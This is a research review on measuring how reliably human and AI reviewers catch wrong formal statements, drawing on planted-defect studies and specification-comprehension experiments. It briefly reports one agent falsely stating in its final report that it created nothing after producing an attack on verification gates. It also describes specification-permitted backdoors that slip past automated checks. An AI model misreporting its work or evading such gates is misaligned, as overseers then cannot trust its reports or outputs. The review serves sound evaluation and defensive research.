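A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 80 per cent in the test, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard margin of error for proportions that works reasonably well with small samples. For an observed proportion *p* in *n* trials, it runs between

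(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, the interval is about 58 to 92 per cent. That could describe someone who misses two errors in five or someone who misses one in twelve. With 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71 and 87 per cent.

Perfect scores should be treated with the same caution. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a planted-defect study of AI code review, reports a test of whether an automatic scorer could tell real claims about code from slightly falsified ones. The scorer made no mistakes in 12 trials, but the paper notes that this result is still consistent with a miss rate of about 25 per cent.

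These calculations treat every review as independent, but results can cluster, as when one careless reviewer misses ten errors or ten reviewers catch the same obvious one. *We Fixed the Scorer First* states in its full title that correcting for such clusters "killed" its own planted-defect result.

A factorial design can test how statement length, reviewer expertise and tools affect detection by varying all three in every combination. It needs fewer reviews than three separate studies because every review contributes to all three comparisons. It can also show whether a tool helps only one kind of reviewer. For example, a study could have 48 reviewers, half of them regular Lean users and half mathematicians new to Lean. A computer assigns a third of each group to plain text, a third to a tool that compares the statement with a reference statement, and a third to highlighting. Each person reads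 20 statements, of which 10 are altered, with equal numbers of short and long ones, for a total of 960 reviews.

| Factor | Levels | How it varies | Altered statements reviewed at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Short, long | Every reviewer reads both | 240 |
| Expertise | Regular Lean users, mathematicians new to Lean | Between reviewers, not at random | 240 |
| Tools | Plain text, comparison, highlighting | Between reviewers, at random | 160 |

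The experimenters would need 80 statements, each in an altered and a faithful version. They would also need six groups of eight people, one group for each combination of two expertise levels and three tools. In each group, one person would read each version of each statement.

The figure of 960 comes from a standard calculation. If all reviews were independent, an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing detection rates of 60 and 80 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, would require about 82 reviews of altered statements on each side of the comparison. But each person contributes several reviews, so this number must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of altered statements per person and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same person. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the requirement rises to 156, just under the 160 available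 for each tool. Reviews of faithful statements double the total.

The value of *ρ* here is a guess. If it were 0.3, each side would need about 300 reviews instead of 156, so the experimenters should run a small pilot to estimate it. The calculation also does not account for testing several comparisons at once or for differences in difficulty between statements.

Testing whether a tool helps newcomers more than experts takes much more work than testing whether it helps at all. Suppose comparison with a reference statement raises detection by 30 percentage points among newcomers and by 10 among regular users. Detecting that 20-point difference takes roughly four times as many reviews as detecting a 20-point effect of the tool itself, because the experimenters have to estimate four detection rates, each from a smaller group. The study would need about 190 people and 3,840 reviews. At 15 minutes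 a review, that is 960 hours of skilled work, compared with 240 for the smaller study. The amount of work may help explain why nobody has run the experiment.

AI reviewers are much easier to test, since the same model can review every statement under every condition. Two methods can then be compared using only the statements on which they disagree. *Fyan* compares a structured audit with a model's direct judgement on the same 300 statements. The audit was right and the direct judgement wrong on 43 statements, and the reverse was true on 24. If the methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100.

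### Errors from a catalogue or from a model

A planter can choose alterations from a fixed catalogue, such as dropping a hypothesis or swapping two quantifiers, or have an AI model devise a new error for each statement. A catalogue makes it easy to repeat a test and to report a detection rate for each kind of error. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) prefer it for this reason in *The Faithfulness Gap*. They needed altered copies of mathematical statements to help an automatic checker recognize errors, and they made them mechanically because AI models often produced nonsense or several errors at once. Their further claim that mechanical alteration guarantees the intended error is too strong, because swapping two adjacent quantifiers, one of their examples, doesn't change the meaning if both are "for all".

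The four classes of error covered 94 per cent of the errors that people found in a sample of an AI translator's output. A short catalogue can therefore represent accidental mistakes fairly well, but it may be a poor guide to what a model would write if it were trying to deceive. Reviewers can also learn a short catalogue during the test and start looking for its entries instead of reading the statement.

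The largest worked example of model-devised errors uses scientific papers, not theorem statements. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5, insert errors into 623 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference. The model first listed a paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages to undermine one of them. The instructions required a serious conceptual flaw that a reader could detect from the text alone. New instances of the same model then discarded errors that were invalid or too easy, and tried to find each remaining error in the altered paper. The team discarded any error that these instances found. Of 13,179 errors, 1,755 survived these filters and a final step that turned the altered files back into readable papers. The team kept one error per paper from each inserting model, for a total of 713.

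Machine-learning researchers checked 58 of the planted errors, with two people judging each one independently. They agreed that 57 were real errors, but a reader could not have identified the other from the paper alone. With a sample this small, the Wilson interval allows up to about 9 per cent of the planted errors to be invalid. The researchers also checked the automatic scoring, which counts an error as found if a passage the reviewing model returns matches the altered text closely enough, or if an AI judge decides that it does. The automatic score differed from the human answer in 7 of 253 cases where two people had agreed.

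GPT 5 was the best reviewer, locating 39.1 per cent of the errors when it could return ten passages per paper and 9.0 per cent when only its first choice counted. The other four models scored between 19.8 and 35.2 per cent with ten passages. The results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

The scores cover only errors that survived a filter for difficulty. The filter removed 93 per cent of GPT 5's errors but only 61 per cent of Gemini's, and reviewers found GPT 5's surviving errors harder to locate. Xi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether GPT 5 wrote subtler errors or discarded more of the easy ones. A test on theorem statements that used such a filter would have the same problem, so its designers should report how many errors they discarded and, ideally, test reviewers on a sample of those too.

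*FLAWS* also scores the models only on altered papers, so it gives no false alarm rate. The number of passages a model returns gives a rough idea of how much a person would have to check. GPT 5 returned about 8.5 per paper, so a person who checked them all would read about 22 for each planted error found. Some of the other passages might point to real mistakes that were already in the papers.

The inserting models in *FLAWS* sometimes refused to write false scientific content, and the team skipped those cases. Refusals caused more trouble for Philipp (2026), whose *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs for programs that check other programs' answers, while a human reviews the specifications. Work has to pass a series of automatic checks, or gates. Philipp first tried to test the gates with autonomous agents instructed to deceive them,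 but safety guardrails made the agents refuse or halt the exercise. One agent had already produced an attack by then, but stated in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp switched to a fixed catalogue of seeded defects and ran them openly through the same gates. He counts this as a limitation, since a catalogue contains only attacks that somebody has thought of.

The catalogue held 61 defects, not counting a rerun of older tests and one case that Philipp analysed without building it. Before any fixes, 14 of the 61 (23 per cent) passed the gates. After the fixes, none did. All 14 were among the 17 defects aimed at the tools that enforce the system's working rules, and none of the 44 aimed at the verified checker and the translation validator got through. The overall pass rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of defects, as does a single detection rate for reviewers who see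 several kinds of planted error.

The zero after the fixes is less reassuring than it looks, because the fixes targeted the defects in this same catalogue. In one class, a reviewer from outside the system devised two more variants after a first fix, and the fix missed both. For the same reason, a reviewer who has practised on a test's planted errors could do well on a second round with those errors, so new ones are needed to show whether training has taught people to read more carefully.

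Philipp did not build a backdoor that the specification permits. A program with such a backdoor meets every written requirement but still does something harmful. The gates check the program against the specification, so they would have no basis for rejecting it. Philipp concludes that only a review of the specification could stop such a backdoor, because the fault is a missing requirement. This conclusion is based on the contents of the specification and what each gate checks. The evaluation did not measure how often a human reviewer would notice the missing requirement.

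## How well do people catch wrong formal statements, and does expertise help?

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from robotics. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked 62 people whether formal specifications would guarantee that a team of robots wins a game. People judged only 45 per cent of the specifications correctly, even though no AI model had tried to disguise the faults. As in a planted-error test, the experimenters knew which specifications were wrong, but the specifications were rules for movement, not theorem statements.

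### The capture-the-flag experiment

Each participant saw a small grid on which a blue team plays capture the flag. Blue wins by reaching the flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red agents, which never move. A specification limits the plans that blue may follow. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true during stated periods of time. Here is a made-up one in the same style:

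F[0,10] (blue is at the flag) ∧ F[0,20] (blue is at home)

F[0,10] means "at some moment between time 0 and time 10", and ∧ means "and". A plan in which blue fetches the flag and carries it home in time satisfies this formula. A plan in which blue starts at home, walks to the flag and stays there doesn't win, but it also satisfies the formula because blue was at home at time 0.

For each specification, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies it wins, some plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it. Both kinds of faulty specification resemble wrong formal statements that can still have valid proofs. A specification that lets blue lose is weaker than intended, like the made-up example, and one that no plan can satisfy is like a vacuous theorem.

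The participants were volunteers from the general public and from formal-methods research groups that the team had emailed. They read an explanation of the game and the notation, then answered practice questions with feedback. Each person then judged 30 cases chosen at random from 60. They earned $5 for finishing and 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorer earned another $25.

Participants scored 13.6 out of 30 on average (45 per cent), with a standard deviation of 6.1 (20 percentage points). This average is better than the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among three answers, but slightly worse than answering "valid" every time, which would have scored about 50 per cent because half of the specifications were valid.

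People were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about specifications that were too weak and let blue lose. Siu and colleagues measure the gap between right and wrong answers with Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations and is not the *d′* used to score reviewers. The value was 0.82 for valid specifications and −1.12 for those that let blue lose, and by convention 0.8 is a large effect.

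The scoring was stricter than a detection rate. A participant who rejected a losing specification because "no plan can satisfy it" got no credit, although in a real review the rejection would have sent the specification back to its author. The published results include only counts of right and wrong answers, so readers can't tell how many faulty specifications people rejected for the wrong reason.

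Siu and colleagues call the tendency to approve "affirmation bias". They suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the made-up example, the obvious plan wins, so a reader has to keep looking to find the one that doesn't. The same shortcut would fail on the definition of `Reachable`, because its only rule makes sense to anyone thinking of an ordinary policy.

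The pay did little to discourage approval. Participants earned as much for a correct approval as for a correct rejection, and approving a faulty specification cost them only the 67 cents. The team notes that mistakes in real validation can get people fired or cause accidents, and that people tend to work harder to avoid losses than to make gains. Penalties for wrong approvals might therefore have made participants more suspicious.

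Neither complexity nor presentation had a statistically significant effect on scores. Scores fell slightly as complexity rose, but all the specifications were short by practical standards, with 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. The team also presented the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the text but did no better with it. The text contained no unfamiliar symbols, so such symbols can't fully explain the low scores.

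Before this experiment, researchers had often claimed that people can easily interpret formal specifications. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic and found 25. None included a test in which anyone other than its own authors interpreted the specifications it produced.

### Does knowing the formal language help?

A reviewer can have three kinds of expertise. One is knowledge of the mathematical subject, which tells them what a statement should claim. Another is knowledge of the formal language and its library, which lets them work out what the statement does claim. The third is practice in finding faults, which means looking for the case that breaks a rule instead of the case its author had in mind. An experienced Lean user may know little about the zeta function, and a number theorist may not know how Lean subtracts natural numbers.

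The Lincoln Laboratory study mostly concerns knowledge of the formal language. Participants rated their familiarity with formal methods from 1 to 5, and the team lowered some ratings after reading people's explanations, because some had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. Familiarity correlated weakly with the score (Spearman's rho 0.279, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly). Squaring the correlation suggests that familiarity accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in people's rank. Education was also a significant predictor, though its simple correlation with the score was not significant.

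The 13 participants with a familiarity rating of 4 or 5 did not answer "valid" significantly less often than the other 49, so there is no sign that familiarity made people more suspicious. But with such a small group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The same 13 people were very confident in their answers, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The less familiar participants were more confident when they were right, but the gap was tiny (*d* = 0.123). If reviewers of theorem statements behave the same way, a project can't decide which approvals to recheck by asking reviewers how sure they are.

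The game was new to everyone, and experts often use specifications without checking them by hand, so it would be unfair to conclude that formal-methods experts can barely read specifications. Many of the experts also came from a different source than the other volunteers, so they may have differed in more than their knowledge of formal methods.

Older studies of trained readers found higher scores. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, a 1990s paper by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, reported four experiments with 120 people who knew Z, a mathematical notation for specifying software. Most were university staff, and the average participant had used Z for 4.6 years. Participants read a short specification and picked the conclusion that followed from it. One of the four options was always that nothing followed.

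The paper gives detailed scores for one experiment, on "if–then" rules. One specification in the experiment describes a nuclear reactor and contains the rule that if the cooler's temperature exceeds the maximum, the reactor's status is not "Ok". If the status is not "Ok", a reader can't conclude anything about the temperature, because something else could have caused the bad status. Anyone who concludes that the cooler was too hot has read "if" as "if and only if".

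Participants scored 98 per cent when the rule's condition held and they only had to apply it, and 83 per cent when they had to reason backwards from a false conclusion. The paper lists 73 and 85 per cent for the two kinds of question where nothing followed, but it seems to swap these figures, since its text and its statistical model both rank questions like the reactor one as the hardest. On the worst versions, up to 45 per cent of participants drew a conclusion that did not follow. Participants were not looking for faulty specifications, but a reviewer who similarly takes "if" for "if and only if" thinks that a statement claims more than it does, and could therefore approve one that is too weak.

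Experience helped more in this experiment than at Lincoln Laboratory. Correct answers correlated with years of using Z (0.41) and with self-rated expertise (0.45). But in the statistical model there is almost no difference between people who called themselves proficient and those who called themselves expert, so the benefit came from no longer being a novice. For one kind of question about realistic material, Vinter and colleagues calculate that an expert would be right 95.6 per cent of the time, and the same formula gives about 79 per cent for a novice.

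People also scored higher on rules with realistic names such as "reactor status" (90 per cent) than on abstract rules about colours and shapes (79 per cent). But in the other experiments, people often did better with abstract material. Realistic names can lead readers to judge a rule by what they know about reactors instead of by its wording.

In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) present their results as evidence against the pessimism about "if–then" rules. They tested 25 students near the end of a university course on Z, using 14 multiple-choice questions to measure understanding. The students answered 89 per cent correctly on mathematical symbols and 79 per cent on "if–then" rules, which fell to 66 per cent when one rule contained another. Even 79 per cent means about one wrong reading in five, which is a lot for someone checking a safety requirement.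 It is also no better than the scores in the earlier experiment, although the questions were different, so the two papers disagree mainly about how to describe the performance.

The students' lowest score, 63 per cent, was for operations that the specification described incompletely. In Z, if the description of an operation doesn't specify what happens to a variable, the variable may have any value afterwards, whereas in an ordinary program it would keep its old value. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think that the students read the specifications as programs. If so, the students assumed a condition that the text did not contain, and a reader could overlook a missing hypothesis in the same way.

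A second questionnaire came closer to checking faithfulness. Each of its 24 tasks asked whether a Z specification correctly represented a situation described in ordinary language. The paper reports which styles the students preferred and how long they took, but not how often they answered correctly.

### What trained readers still misread

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began their study after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake in a short introduction to linear temporal logic. This logic expresses rules with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The audience had some knowledge of the logic, but neither they nor the speaker noticed the mistake.

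The team ran three rounds with students from an applied logic course (90, 57 and 11 people) and one with 29 researchers, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. The team used the first round to find revealing questions. In the other three, participants translated between formulas and English in both directions.

| Share of wrong answers | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
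|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Writing: English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Researchers did better than students at both reading and writing formal statements, but their advantage is clearer in writing. In the reading task, each researcher translated only three formulas into English, giving 87 answers in total, compared with 285 from the 57 students. Even if every answer is treated as independent, a gap as large as the one between 15 and 23 per cent would arise by chance about one time in ten. For the writing task, the chance is below one in a hundred. The researchers also saw some reworded questions, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Reviewers mostly read, so skill at writing formal statements may be a poor basis for choosing them.

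One formula was, in words, "if the red light is on, it is on three steps later". It applies only to the first moment because it has no "always" in front. Four researchers translated it as if it did, out of about 17 who would have seen it, since each researcher saw three of the five reading questions. Four of the 11 students in the last round made the same mistake. The equivalent mistake with a theorem statement would be reading a claim about one case as a claim about all cases.

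Another formula requires that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Several people translated this as "red blinks forever", but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula vacuously, because the condition never applies. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, and suggest that people might have avoided the error if the question had also asked for one sequence of lights that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

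In a further task, participants judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers for the tendency to approve they had seen in their own data. Correct answers generally outnumbered wrong ones, and the difference was not significant in only one comparison, which involved sequences that violated the formula. This fits an affirmation bias, but in people who had studied the logic it was much milder than in the capture-the-flag game. The task was also easier, because participants chose between two answers and checked one sequence instead of every possible plan.

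### Does knowing the mathematics help?

Van Bommel's *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes an eye-tracking study by Inglis and Alcock (2012) in which undergraduates and academic mathematicians judged whether written arguments were valid proofs. All of the mathematicians rejected the arguments that contained clear mistakes, and the undergraduates did so about half of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly on arguments whose validity was debatable.

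For clear mistakes, this is a much bigger effect of expertise than any study of formal specifications found. But the mathematicians were checking proofs, and the eye movements suggest that they succeeded by checking whether each step followed from the one before, which a kernel now does. They spent more of their time on this than the undergraduates, who spent more on the formulas. Someone excellent at checking steps could be much worse at judging whether a statement matches the intended idea.

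Faithfulness is sometimes debatable, as with the miniF2F problem about three fractions. The lack of a difference on debatable arguments suggests that more mathematical training may not bring reviewers closer to agreement on such cases.

### Experts who know both

In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) used their system of AI agents to translate 20 research papers on mathematical optimization into Lean, complete with proofs. All of the code compiled, and an AI checker had compared the statements with their sources before the system proved them. Four experts in optimization, each with experience of large Lean projects, then read the results. Each expert reviewed five papers and then audited five that another expert had reviewed.

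According to the paper's text, they judged 21 of 494 statements unfaithful, but its table of per-paper results adds up to 24 of 497, and 494 is the number of Lean files. The error rate is between 4 and 5 per cent on either count. The errors were in seven of the 20 papers, and a quarter of the statements in one of those were unfaithful. Nobody planted these errors, but every one came with a valid proof, so they are closer than most benchmark errors to what an untrusted model could submit.

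One source paper claims that the path of a certain system converges to a limit if a technical condition called the Kadec–Klee property holds. The Lean version assumes the Kadec–Klee property and concludes the same property, so its whole proof is `id`, the function that returns its input. Knowledge of either Lean or the mathematics could reveal this error. A Lean user who compares the hypothesis with the conclusion will see that they match, and a mathematician will notice that the statement leaves out the system's path.

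Another error would be much harder to catch for a Lean user who doesn't know the mathematics. The source theorem states, among other things, that the speed of a system with friction falls to zero faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is time. The Lean version assumed that the speed falls to zero, along with several other facts that the source derives in its proof. These assumptions look like ordinary hypotheses in Lean, so to recognize the error, a reviewer has to know which facts the source assumes and which it proves.

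An added hypothesis is sometimes acceptable. In formalizing a theorem from a third paper, the AI system added two assumptions that the printed theorem does not list. The experts accepted them because the printed proof relies on both and introduces one with the words "by hypothesis". A reviewer who compared only the two theorem statements would probably have flagged the Lean version, which would have been a false alarm by the experts' standard.

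Two readers checked every paper, but Bai and colleagues publish only their combined verdicts. Without separate verdicts, nobody can use the overlap between the readers' finds to estimate roughly how many errors each missed, the method used for the two hypothetical checkers of FormalMATH. Bai and colleagues also don't say whether the second reader saw the first reader's notes, which would make the overlap a poor basis for that estimate. The review shows that experts can find errors that both Lean and an AI checker let through, but it gives no detection rate.

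Even with separate lists, the estimate would probably be too favourable, because both readers may miss the same errors. In the pilot for the Z experiments, every participant made the same mistake when translating one simple piece of specification into English. Vinter and colleagues warn that a team's own reviews could overlook such errors, since everyone misreads the text the same way. An optimization expert paired with a Lean specialist from another field might therefore catch more errors than two people with the same training.

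### Practice in finding faults

Siu and colleagues suggest that experience with breaking rules may help a reviewer more than experience with writing them, but their experiment did not test this. They point to quality assurance, auditing and law as professions that train people to look for violations, and they write that formal methods courses include little practice in checking specifications by hand.

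A classroom exercise gives some idea of how people do without such practice. Zerr and Zerr (2011), as summarized by van Bommel, had mathematics students review each other's proofs using a worksheet. Of 52 incorrect first drafts, the reviewers passed 38 per cent as correct and fully addressed the problems in only 35 per cent. Only two of the 53 correct drafts received suggestions that would have made them wrong. These were ordinary proofs with accidental errors, but the students had the same tendency to approve as the capture-the-flag players.

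Zerr and Zerr think the students passed so many faulty proofs because they were used to seeing correct ones. The same could be true of experienced Lean users. Most of the definitions they read come from Mathlib, where other people have already reviewed them, so they may learn what a good definition looks like without getting much practice with bad ones. In a similar peer-review exercise, the teachers thought the reviews improved considerably during the course, but they had no comparison group. A better test would give some Lean users an hour of practice on misformalizations, with feedback, and others an hour of ordinary Lean exercises. Both groups would then review new statements, and comparing their *d′* scores would show whether the practice had helped.

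## Does detection fall as statements get longer?

In an experiment on computer code, reviewers found a smaller share of the errors in longer pieces. They spent more time on these pieces, but not in proportion to the extra length. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent test on theorem statements. Measuring the length of a theorem statement also takes some care, because a reviewer may have to read far more than the line that begins with "theorem".

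### What counts as length

The claim in `policy_safe`, the vacuous theorem about an AI agent's policy, fits on one printed line: `∀ s : State, Reachable s → ¬ Forbidden s`. It has 11 symbols, counting every occurrence of each name, operator and punctuation mark. Its nesting depth is four, because "for all" contains "implies", which contains "not", which contains `Forbidden s`. The statement is short by all these measures, but nobody can tell what it claims without reading the definitions of `State`, `Reachable` and `Forbidden`. The definition of `Reachable` depends on `step`, and `step` depends on the policy itself, which could be a program of any size. The error is in `Reachable`, so a reviewer who reads only the theorem line can't find it.

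An author could make the line even shorter by defining `SafePolicy` as the whole claim and writing `theorem policy_safe : SafePolicy`. A reviewer would then have to open two definitions instead of one to find the error. The number of definitions a reviewer has to open is therefore a better guide to the work involved than the length of the theorem line.

That number can be large. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, describe a Lean version of a logic textbook that doesn't rely on Mathlib. One early lemma takes up a single Lean theorem but depends, directly or indirectly, on 79 declarations from 11 items in the book. (Some of the 79 may serve only the proof, which a reviewer can skip.)

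Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, picture such dependencies as a tower and give an example from Euclidean geometry. The bottom layer holds basic notions, such as points and being on the same side of a line, and the axioms that govern them. The next layer uses these to define angles and triangles. Notation, lemmas and automated proof tools come above that, and the theorem is at the top. To check what the theorem means, a reviewer needs the bottom two layers and the notation, but not the lemmas or the proof tools.

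The count also depends on what the reviewer already trusts. Reviewers could rely on Mathlib's definitions for the Riemann proof, but not for the textbook lemma.

### Three models of a reader

Suppose a statement has *L* elements, such as clauses or short definitions, and exactly one contains an error. Three simple models of the reader give different predictions about detection. Their numbers are only illustrative.

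Under **constant care**, the reader spends the same time on each element however many there are, so the detection rate does not depend on *L*. Someone who catches 80 per cent of errors in statements with 20 elements also catches 80 per cent in statements with 160, but takes eight times as long.

**Fixed time budget.** The reader spends the same total time on every statement and divides it evenly among the elements. If each second spent on the faulty element brings the same small chance of noticing the error, the chance of missing it shrinks exponentially with the time spent there. That time is the total divided by *L*, so

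detection rate = 1 − exp(−*c*/*L*)

where *c* is higher for a more perceptive reader or a longer total time. With *c* = 40, the detection rate is about 86 per cent for 20 elements, 63 per cent for 40, 39 per cent for 80 and 22 per cent for 160. Doubling the reader's time doubles *c*, which exactly offsets a doubling of *L*. Constant care is therefore what the formula gives when time grows in proportion to length.

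A reader who stops at a certain depth opens the definitions named in the theorem, and perhaps the definitions those rely on, but takes the remaining names on trust and so catches no errors below that point. Suppose a theorem line names three definitions, each of which relies on three more, making 13 pieces of text in all. A reader who stops after the first three definitions has read four of the 13. If this reader catches 80 per cent of the errors in what they read, and the error is equally likely to be in any piece, the overall detection rate is about 25 per cent. Extra time doesn't help unless the reader uses it to open deeper definitions.

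### Small and large code changes

The Lincoln Laboratory experiment on robot specifications found no significant effect of complexity, as we would expect if reviewers' care stayed constant. But its specifications were all short, and Siu and colleagues think that stronger influences on the scores may have hidden an effect. Nesting within a formula is also easier to see than a chain of definitions, because the reader has the whole formula in view.

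Experiments on code review cover a wider range of lengths. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 developers, nearly all professionals, to review three changes to a text editor's code. Everyone reviewed a small change first and then two large ones in random order, with no time limit.

| Change | Lines shown | Average time | Time per line | Share of all errors found |
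|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 8.5 minutes | 16 seconds | 59% |
| Large, new search feature | 233 | 26.9 minutes | 7 seconds | 35% |
| Large, reorganized code | 490 | 23.9 minutes | 3 seconds | 35% |

The changes contained different mixtures of errors, so the last column isn't a fair comparison. For a fairer one, the researchers planted the same kind of error once in the small change and twice in one of the large ones. Each was a call that passes two values to a function in the wrong order. A reader can find this error only by comparing the call with the function's definition, much as a reader of `policy_safe` has to look up `Reachable`. Of the 50 developers, 38 (76 per cent) caught the swap in the small change. In the large change, 19 (38 per cent) caught one swap and 16 (32 per cent) caught the other. Twenty developers caught the swap in the small change but missed the one that 19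 caught, and one developer did the reverse.

If the developers had spent as much time per line on the large change as on the small one, the formula would give 76 per cent for both. If they had spent the same total time on each, it would give 9 to 17 per cent for the large change, depending on which large change held the swaps. They actually spent about three times as much time on changes with 8 to 16 times as many lines. With their actual time per line, the formula gives 45 per cent for the 233-line change and 22 per cent for the 490-line one. The observed rates lie between these two figures, so less time per line could explain much of the drop.

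Two results don't fit this explanation well. Reviewers gave the 490-line change less than half as much time per line as the 233-line change, but found the same share of its errors. Much of the longer change was code that had merely moved, which may need less attention. Reviewers also spent about a third less time on their second large review than on their first, but caught the swaps about as often (18 of 50, against 17). Practice may have made up for the shorter time.

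The small change always came first, so tiredness could have lowered the scores on the large ones, although scores stayed steady between the two large reviews, which counts against this. The large changes were also more complicated and contained more errors of other kinds. The experiment used the same kind of error at different lengths, but not the identical error, so the swaps in the large changes may have been harder to see.

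The distance between related pieces of text may matter as well as total length. Baum and colleagues tested the working memory of 45 of the developers, meaning their ability to hold several things in mind while doing something else. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the errors that require comparing separate parts of the code, though the correlation was modest (Kendall's tau 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). For errors visible in one place, the correlation was almost exactly zero. A reviewer following a chain of definitions has to remember what each earlier one said, so a long chain could cause misses even when the reviewer has plenty of time.

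### Errors near the end

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (*First Come First Served*, 2022) kept the length the same and changed the position of the errors. They asked 106 developers to review a code change spread over five files of 44 to 63 lines each, without telling them that it contained planted errors. They put one error in the first file and another in the last, choosing at random which went where.

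One of the errors closely resembles a misformalization. According to a comment in ordinary language, customers at levels 2 to 4 get a 10 per cent discount, but the code gives it only to levels 3 and 4. When the file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61 per cent) found the error, compared with 18 of 50 (36 per cent) when it came last. The other error was a missing instruction that led to a wrong shipping charge. Reviewers found it 52 per cent of the time when its file came first and 43 per cent when it came last, a difference that chance could easily explain. The effects of position on the two errors do not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that position matters only for errors like the discount.

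Position would have no effect if reviewers read every file with the same care or divided their time evenly between files. They did not divide their time evenly, as the first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. If detection depended only on viewing time, it would have fallen from 61 to about 48 per cent for the discount error and from 52 to about 41 per cent for the shipping error. Shorter viewing could account for all of the smaller drop but only about half of the larger one. Reviewers may also pay less attention to each line as they go on. They don't seem to notice this, since nearly three-quarters said that position had not affected whether they found the discount error.

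In Lean, a definition normally has to come before anything that uses it, so a reviewer who reads a file from top to bottom sees the deepest definitions first and the theorem last. A reviewer who starts from the theorem and looks up each unfamiliar name reaches the deepest definitions last, if at all. If both reviewers' attention fades as they read, they would tend to miss different errors in the same file, which is a reason to have one person read in each direction.

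### Defects per line

CM Crossroads, a website about software development, recommends reviewing about 200 lines of code at a time and never more than 400. This advice is based on the number of defects reviewers found per line, which fell as reviews got larger. But that number can fall even if reviewers are just as likely to catch any given error. Suppose a reviewer finds 4 of the 5 errors in 100 lines, and 8 of the 10 errors in 400 lines. The detection rate is 80 per cent both times, but the number found per 100 lines drops from 4 to 2 because the longer code has fewer errors per line.

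Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, cite several studies in which larger pieces of software had proportionally fewer defects. They also warn about an analysis that compared defects per line with the number of lines, because size appeared on both sides of the equation. Even if the number of defects found were unrelated to size, defects per line would fall as size increased.

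Their own study covers 340 reviews of specifications, designs and code at a Lucent site in Nuremberg. Preparation time predicted the number of defects reviewers found better than document size did. For specifications, the standardized effect was 0.77 for preparation time and 0.11 for size. Reviewers spent only slightly more time preparing for larger specifications (0.17), which is close to a fixed time budget. Preparation time was also the stronger predictor for designs and code, but by a smaller margin. Since nobody knew how many defects each document contained, these figures don't directly measure detection rates. Reviewers may also have taken longer because they were finding more defects.

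Slower reviews found more defects in five avionics projects reported in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020). Developers who reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14 per cent of the defects. Colleagues who inspected it at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68 per cent. If the chance of noticing a defect per second were the same, reading 3.5 times as slowly would raise 14 per cent to only about 41, so part of the improvement probably came from having someone other than the author read the code.

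### Long contexts and AI models

Longer inputs can also make AI models worse at writing formal mathematics. Feng and colleagues asked models to translate textbook items into Lean, giving them the declarations each item depends on. When the same items came with additional declarations that were related but not needed, the supplied code grew from an average of 359 lines to 1,383, and every model's success rate fell. The experiment did not test reviewing, but detection rates could fall too, because a model reviewing a long file also has to work out which definitions matter.

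In the same project, an AI agent made an accidental error while translating a long definition from the textbook, and the early checks missed it. The definition lists rules for reasoning with "for all" and "there exists". One rule allows a proof to go from a claim about *y* to the same claim about everything, provided that the proof has assumed nothing about *y*. Without this proviso, assuming that *y* is even would be enough to conclude that every number is even. The proviso appears at the very end of the definition, and the agent left it out. The agents later failed repeatedly to prove a theorem that depended on the rule, and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert had to trace the problem to its source. Feng and colleagues blame the length of the definition. That is plausible given the effect of file position on human reviewers, but one case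 can't rule out that the agent would have dropped the proviso from a short definition too.

### Separating the models

An experiment on theorem statements could distinguish between the three models by changing length and depth separately. The experimenters would plant the same error, such as the missing starting rule, in statements with 20, 40, 80 and 160 elements. The added elements would have to be faithful definitions that the claim uses, since reviewers could skip padding. In another set, the experimenters would keep the length fixed and move the error from one definition away from the theorem to two or three. Some reviewers would have unlimited time, and others would have the same time limit for every statement.

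| Comparison | Constant care | Fixed time budget | Stopping at a certain depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer statement, unlimited time | Same detection, more time spent | Lower detection, same time spent | Same detection if the error is above the stopping point |
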